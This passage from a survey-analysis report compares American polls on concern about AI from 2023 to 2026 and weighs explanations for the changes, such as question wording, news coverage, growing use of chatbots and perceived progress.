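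The main obstacle is cost. Rethink Priorities left the open question about extinction out of its large *Pulse* survey because written answers take respondents too much time. For its smaller British survey, it had a language model sort the answers into categories and then checked them by hand, which makes sorting cheaper but does not shorten the interview. Using small samples to save money makes modest changes hard to detect. For a change from 12% to 15% to exceed its margin of error, assuming a design effect of 1.5, each survey would need about 1,500 people to answer the open question, five times as many as the Existential Risk Observatory used.

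## What explains the movements: question wording, experience of AI, or fatigue

The American surveys disagree about what happened to concern between 2023 and 2024. Apart from Pew's, most of them show a rise since then.

| Pollster | Measure | 2023 to 2024 | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited | Steady (52% to 51%) | Steady (52% in 2026) |
| Gallup | More harm than good | Fell (40% to 31%) | Rose (39% in 2026) |
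| Gallup | AI will reduce US jobs | Steady (75%) | Rose (79% in 2026) |
| YouGov | Concerned about extinction | Fell (46% to 36%) | Rose (45% in 2026) |
| Rethink Priorities | Worry at least a fair amount | Rose (28% to 40%), new panel | Little change (44% in early 2025) |
| AI Policy Institute | More concerned than excited | Fell (62% to 50%), new panel | Rose (56% in 2026) |
| Sentience Institute | Support a ban on sentient AI | Unclear (62% to 66%) | No later reading |
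| Existential Risk Observatory | Name AI as a cause of extinction | Unclear (12% to 15%) | Rose (24%) |

The two series with a new panel deserve the least weight. The main puzzle is why Pew's figure held steady while Gallup's measure of harm and YouGov's measure of fear fell. There are five plausible explanations, and several could be true at once: the questions measure different things, the first readings came when AI news coverage peaked in 2023, more people had experience of AI, news about catastrophe declined, and people thought progress had stalled. The last two are parts of the fatigue hypothesis.

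### Weighing benefits against harms

Gallup's net-harm figure can fall even if nobody worries less. Suppose ten people score AI's harm and its benefits from 0 to 10. They answer "more harm" if their harm score is at least two points higher, "more good" if their benefits score is at least two points higher, and "equal" otherwise. All ten give harm a 6. In the first year, they give benefits 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 8, so four people answer "more harm", five "equal" and one "more good".

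Then one of the people who scored the benefits at 4 gets used to writing letters with a chatbot and raises the score to 5. "More harm" drops from 40% to 30% and "equal" rises from 50% to 60%, much as in Gallup's 2023 and 2024 surveys. Perceived harm has not changed, and the average score for benefits has risen by only a tenth of a point.

Pew's question also contrasts a positive response with a negative one, but the positive response is excitement. People can find a spellchecker useful without being excited about it. If this explanation is right, Americans should have warmed to AI without becoming excited about it, while staying as worried as before.

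That is roughly what happened between YouGov (2024) and YouGov (2025), which asked people to pick their feelings about advances in AI from a list. From March 2024 to March 2025, the share who were impressed rose from 17% to 23%, the hopeful share from 19% to 24% and the curious share from 29% to 35%. All three changes slightly exceed their margins of error. The share who were scared stayed at 22% and the excited share at 19%. But the first of these surveys took place only two months before Gallup's second reading, so the comparison mostly covers the year after the fall that Gallup found.

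Evidence from the year of the fall itself gives less support to the idea that growing benefits lowered Gallup's figure. YouGov asked about the overall effects on society of a list of technologies, including AI, a question that, like Gallup's, requires people to weigh good against bad. The share calling AI's effects negative was 35% in June 2023 and 36% in March 2024, and it did not drop to 28% until December. If growing benefits had lowered Gallup's figure by May 2024, they should have lowered YouGov's by March.

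Another poll suggests that at least one benefit had become less attractive. In March 2023 the polling firm Public First surveyed 2,052 American adults for *What does the public think about AI?* by Dupont, Wride and colleagues (2023), and published a second edition in May 2024. Support for using AI to diagnose patients was 47% in the first survey and 37% in the second. The wording may have changed a little, but a ten-point drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public saw more and more good in AI.

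People may also have changed what they meant by "AI", which Dreksler and colleagues call a "varied and shifting concept". When YouGov asked in March 2024 what first came to mind when people thought of AI, 21% said robots, 19% chatbots and 12% text generation. Awareness of ChatGPT had nearly doubled in Public First's surveys over the previous year. Some of Gallup's respondents may have been thinking of robots from films in 2023 and of a tool that helps with homework in 2024. This would have affected Pew's results less, because Pew explained AI in a sentence before asking about it. Nobody seems to have asked YouGov's question in 2023, so this explanation remains a guess.

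Differences between the questions can't explain the fall in YouGov's extinction series. The question in that series doesn't mention benefits, and finding a chatbot useful is no reason to think a future system is safe. People who like a technology may still rate all of its dangers lower, but that would be a real fall in worry.

### First readings at the height of the news

YouGov first asked about extinction in April 2023 and Gallup first asked about harm that May, when warnings about AI were widespread. If those first readings were unusually high, later ones would have been lower even if nothing happened in 2024 to reduce concern. In that case, concern should have fallen within months of those warnings, in most of the series that began that spring.

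YouGov's extinction series fits this quite well. About a third of its fall had happened by November 2023, or more if unsure respondents are excluded. Gallup's second reading came a year after its first, so its fall could have happened just as early.

Public First's surveys started in March 2023, when the pause letter was at most a few days old, so they should show a rise, and they do. Americans were about a fifth more likely to choose negative emotions about AI in the 2024 survey than the year before. The extinction question is less informative. In 2024, 22% saw more than a 10% chance that a superintelligence would cause human extinction within 100 years. The 2023 report gives the share who saw at least a 10% chance as both 19% and "just over a quarter", so the share may have risen or fallen.

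Other series contradict the idea of a brief peak. Rethink Priorities' series also began in April 2023, and its measure of daily worry rose, though the change of panel makes the size of the rise uncertain. Pew's measure also jumped in 2023 and stayed at its new level. Gallup asked about jobs and harm in the same interviews, and the answers about jobs had not changed a year later.

Concern may therefore have peaked only on questions about topics in the news. The headlines were about extinction, while people had been reading about automation for years. That would explain YouGov's early fall, but Gallup's question about harm is as broad as Pew's, and it is not clear why the news would have raised concern temporarily in Gallup's surveys and permanently in Pew's.

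### Growing experience of AI

In YouGov's surveys, the share of Americans using AI at least weekly rose from 22% in March 2024 to 28% a year later, and to 37% in YouGov (2026). Over the same three surveys, the share who never used it fell from 37% to 31% and then 26%. If experience reassures people, users should be less worried than non-users, and worry should fall as use spreads.

Some evidence fits the idea that experience of AI makes people less concerned about it. In YouGov's March 2025 survey, half of adults under 30 used AI at least weekly, compared with 9% of those aged 65 and over. Asked how they felt about AI, 29% of the younger group chose "concerned", compared with 66% of the older group. But the two groups differ in many other ways, which could also explain the gap in concern.

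People who say they know a lot about AI are no less worried than those who say they know less. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March telephone poll of 1,397 randomly selected adults, grouped respondents by how much they felt they knew about AI.

| Self-rated knowledge of AI | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned | Very or somewhat excited |
|---|---|---|---|
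| A great deal | 50% | 79% | 44% |
| A good amount | 39% | 83% | 44% |
| Just some | 35% | 83% | 37% |
| Hardly anything | 31% | 70% | 12% |

The most knowledgeable group was the most likely to be very concerned, and it was also far more excited than the least knowledgeable group. Similarly, MarketingProfs reports that in YouGov's December 2024 survey, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents. That group was small, and if it made up a tenth of the sample, as it did in March 2024, its margin of error was about 12 points. Gallup found in 2024 that the most knowledgeable people saw more good in AI than others did, but just as much harm. Experience of AI may therefore lower a net-harm figure without changing how worried people are.

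A link between use and opinion doesn't show which came first. The University of South Carolina, in its AI tracker for summer 2025 (USC, 2025), concluded that positive attitudes lead people to adopt AI. If 20% of people use AI, and 30% of them see more harm than good compared with 45% of non-users, the total is 42%. If use then spreads to half the population and makes newcomers think like the existing users, the total falls to 37.5%. But if the people who liked AI were just the first to try it, no opinions change and the total stays at 42%. The share of users who see more harm than good then rises to 39%, because 45% of the newcomers still hold that view.

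New ChatGPT users can explain at most part of the fall in Gallup's figure. Pew found that the share of people who had ever used ChatGPT grew by five points between July 2023 and early 2024. If only these new users had changed their minds, Gallup's figure would have fallen by at most five points, rather than nine.

Public First recorded faster growth in the share who had used ChatGPT more than once, from 20% to 35%. For new users alone to explain the fall in "more harm" answers, three in five of them would still have had to give up that answer, which only two in five Americans had chosen in the first place. People who already used AI, or who still didn't, must have changed their answers too, perhaps because of what they saw colleagues or children do with AI.

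Gallup's results by age offer some support for experience of AI as an explanation. Half of adults under 35 had already used ChatGPT by March 2023, compared with a third of all adults, so many of the people who first used it over the following year must have been older. Nearly all of the fall in perceived harm came from people over 30.

Over time, however, use and worry have often risen together. In Public First's surveys, repeated use of ChatGPT nearly doubled while negative emotions grew. In USC's surveys, the share who had used ChatGPT or similar tools for work or study rose from 43% in late 2024 to about half in summer 2025. Among users, 80% said AI made them more productive, up 20 points from a year before. The share who considered AI's overall impact negative still rose from 22% to 28%.

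Quinnipiac University found a stronger version of this pattern a year later. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who had used AI to research topics that interested them rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% to 55%.

Experience may matter more for what people expect of their own lives than for what they expect of society, because people learn little from a good experience with a chatbot about what AI will do to elections or other people's jobs. The share of YouGov's respondents who expected AI to affect their own lives positively rose from 25% in March 2024 to 31% in spring 2026, and the negative share was 28% both times. Over the same two years, the share expecting negative effects on society grew from 42% to 46%. When YouGov asked in early 2026 about effects so far, 30% said AI had been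 good for their own life and 26% said it had been bad, while 29% said it had been good for society and 43% said it had been bad.

### Less news about catastrophe

If headlines about extinction make people fear it, that fear should fall when such headlines become less common. The counts of news stories do not show that this coverage fell in 2024, but experiments can at least test whether the headlines affect fear.

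In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three experiments with 10,800 people. They tested whether talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. The first took place on 1 February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second on 21 May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third on 13 June with 4,800 Americans.

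Hoes and Gilardi assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, on a different topic for each group: AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. To keep the writing style consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

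| Effect of reading about catastrophic risks | Scale | Effect | Significant after correction for many tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe, February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe, June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe, June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms, February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
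| AI's capability to cause immediate harms, June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |

An effect of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 people in 100 moving up one step while the others did not move. The warnings did not consistently reduce worry about immediate harms. In May they seemed to lower the perceived impact of those harms by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction. In June the estimate was slightly positive. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophe.

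These effects are large enough to matter for the trend. When answers to YouGov's extinction question are scored from 1 to 4, leaving out people who were unsure, the average fell from 2.56 in April 2023 to 2.34 in March 2025. That fall of 0.22 is about 7% of the scale's range. The five headlines moved answers on the five-point scale by about as much, 6% or 7% of its range. The comparison is rough, because one question is about what AI could cause and the other is about how concerned people are.

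However, participants gave their ratings straight after reading, and Hoes and Gilardi report no later survey of the same people. The experiments therefore do not show how long the effect lasts, and this explanation depends on that. Fear would fall soon after the headlines stopped if the effect fades within weeks, but would stay high long afterward if one article leaves a lasting impression.

The participants were also unusual because they all came from Prolific. Pauketat and colleagues found that Prolific users know AI better and find it less threatening than people on other panels do. The participants may be harder to frighten because they have already heard the arguments, or easier because they start out less afraid.

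The experiments offer a small test of fatigue. If Americans had grown numb to warnings of extinction in the first half of 2024, the headlines should have had less effect in June than in February, but the effects on the five-point scale were nearly the same. Participants were paid to read the headlines, however, so the test does not capture fatigue that leads people to scroll past them at home.

Less news about catastrophe should have reduced fear of extinction more than other worries, and that seems to have happened up to the summer of 2024. Workers' fear for their own jobs hardly changed between July 2023 and August 2024, while fear of extinction fell. By December, YouGov's respondents were also less worried about jobs, the economy and AI's accuracy, which fewer stories about extinction would hardly explain. Nor would fewer such stories explain much of Gallup's nine-point fall, since the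 headlines had only a weak and inconsistent effect on how people rated AI's everyday harms.

### The belief that progress had stalled

This explanation holds only if Americans came to think in 2024 that AI was improving more slowly. Answers to the few survey questions on the subject suggest the opposite.

In March 2023, Public First found that 42% thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, 35% about as fast and 6% more slowly. In its 2024 survey, 51% thought it was developing faster than expected. If the second sample was about as large as the first, the margin of error for the change is around four points. Expectations of when a machine would be as smart as a human barely changed. In 2023, 56% thought one would exist by the end of the 2030s, compared with 55% a year later. In both years, 28% thought one already existed.

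Public First's respondents were more experienced with AI than Americans in general. A third of them had used ChatGPT by March 2023, while Pew found that only 18% of Americans had by that July. The survey came out in May 2024, before the business press turned gloomy in August. It is good evidence about the period when Gallup measured a fall, but not about the autumn.

YouGov asked before and after that summer whether AI would become more intelligent than people. In March 2024, 58% of Americans thought it already was or was likely to be eventually. In March 2025, 60% thought so, and the share who thought it unlikely had gone from 23% to 24%. The margin of error is about 5.5 points, so this belief may have fallen slightly, but a large fall that lasted until spring is not possible. The figure was apparently 63% in YouGov's *How likely do you think it is that artificial intelligence (AI) will*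 (2023), a poll of 20,810 adults. Among people with an opinion, it was about 73% in 2023, 72% in 2024 and 71% in 2025.

The word "eventually" limits what this question can detect, because someone disappointed by the chatbots of 2024 could still expect machines to overtake people one day. Another YouGov question has the same weakness. According to Our World in Data's *Robots will surpass human intelligence in the future* (2026), about 1,000 adults answer it twice a year, and two of its surveys fell in late June 2024 and early January 2025. But respondents choose only whether robots already have, will or will never "develop higher levels of intelligence than humans", so someone whose expected date moved from 2030 to 2070 would give the same answer both times.

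Later surveys show no sign that the public had dismissed AI. Public First's 2025 edition reported that AI was still developing faster than Americans expected. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 51% thought AI was moving faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast and 8% not as fast. According to TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is*, an Economist/YouGov poll also found that 51% were surprised by the speed and 71% thought AI was developing too quickly. The share who found AI slower than expected was small in both 2023 and 2026. It might have grown for a few months in late 2024, when YouGov's figures were lowest, but a brief loss of confidence after the summer cannot explain falls that began in 2023 or had ended by May 2024.

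Fear and expected progress may also be less closely connected than the fatigue hypothesis assumes. In spring 2026, YouGov asked people how AI compared with professionals at 22 tasks, and how it would compare in ten years. Respondents expected little improvement. For driving, 14% thought AI was already better than people, and 22% thought it would be in ten years. The figures were 22% and 31% for diagnosing illness, the biggest difference on the list, and 34% and 37% for writing software. For translation, the ten-year figure was slightly lower than the present one. Yet 45% of the same sample were concerned that AI would end the human race. Many people evidently do not base that fear on how much they expect AI to improve, so lower expectations of progress would not necessarily reduce it.

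### What the rises of 2025 and 2026 imply

The fall in concern in 2024 and the rise in 2026 involved different people and partly different worries, so they need not have the same cause. In Gallup's 2024 survey, perceived harm dropped among people over 30, while expectations about jobs did not change. In 2026, perceived harm rose most among adults under 30, and the share expecting AI to reduce jobs also rose, by six points overall and by 13 points in that age group. Quinnipiac University recorded a still larger rise in the share expecting fewer jobs, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

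The rise in Quinnipiac's net-harm figure seems to have come mainly from more people expecting harm, rather than fewer expecting benefits. The share who expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives fell by only four points, from 38% to 34%, while the share who expected more harm than good rose by 11. Some of that increase came from people who had previously given no opinion, but even among those who gave one, the share expecting more harm rose from 54% to 62%. The positive feelings that had spread by March 2025 also largely persisted. In spring 2026, 23% of YouGov's respondents were hopeful about AI and 21% were impressed, nearly the same as a year earlier.

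The rises also make the 2023 readings look less exceptional. In 2026, Gallup's and YouGov's figures came within a point of their original levels without another pause letter. Jacob Coxon's resignation, which revived talk of extinction, came months after YouGov's spring survey. Something else must have raised the figures, and it could also have contributed to concern in 2023.

In the later years, use of AI kept growing while opinion of it got worse, so people do not simply worry less the more they use it. Experience could still explain the movements if first contact reassures people and longer use shows them what AI might do to their jobs. Young adults, the heaviest users, fit this pattern, though they also had the most reason to worry about starting a career. If the explanation is right, the fall in concern could have come from older people trying chatbots for the first time, and the rise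 from younger people who had used them for years.

YouGov's figure for fear of extinction rose six points in the three months to June 2025. A rise that fast looks more like a response to news than to slow changes in people's experience of AI, although it only just exceeds the margin of error. If news of catastrophe drives this fear, such news should have increased again before June, but we can't check this without monthly counts of the stories. News about catastrophe also could not by itself explain the growing worry about jobs.

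A change in how fast people think AI is advancing, such as a belief in a slowdown, is a poor explanation for either a fall or a rise in Gallup's figure. Perceptions of AI's pace seem to have been the same when worry was low and when it was high. In spring 2024, when Gallup's figure was 31%, 51% found AI faster than expected. The share was also 51% in March 2026, the year Gallup's figure reached 39%. The polls differ in method, so the match may be partly luck.

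### Why yearly readings cannot settle the cause

Gallup's series has four readings, so it shows only three changes, fewer than the number of proposed explanations. AI use grew in all three intervals, but perceived harm fell in the first, did not change in the second and rose in the third. With so few readings, almost any explanation can be made to fit by adding one special event, such as the news of 2023 or the job fears of 2026.

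The readings also don't show when a change happened. Perceived harm could have fallen from 40% to 31% in June 2023, as the headlines faded, and then stayed there. Or it could have remained at 40% until February 2024 and fallen when people began to use chatbots at work. Gallup's surveys in May of each year would show the same figures in both cases. The first case would support the idea of a peak, and the second the idea that experience reassures people.

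A yearly spring survey could have missed the dip that YouGov recorded in December 2024. YouGov's previous survey of this kind was nine months earlier, so even its figures cannot date the dip closely enough to link it to any one of the events in that period, which included a presidential election, a slump in technology shares and steady growth in the use of AI.

More frequent surveys would show more precisely when concern changed, but several possible causes would still be changing at once. Experiments could separate them. Hoes and Gilardi's design would need only a follow-up questionnaire, sent to the same people after a week, a month and six months, to show how fast the effect of a frightening headline wears off. To test the effect of experience, researchers could give a random half of a group of non-users a free chatbot subscription and some help using it, then ask everyone about harm,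 benefits and extinction over the following year. If the two halves still gave the same answers at the end, growing use would be an unlikely cause of the changes in 2024.
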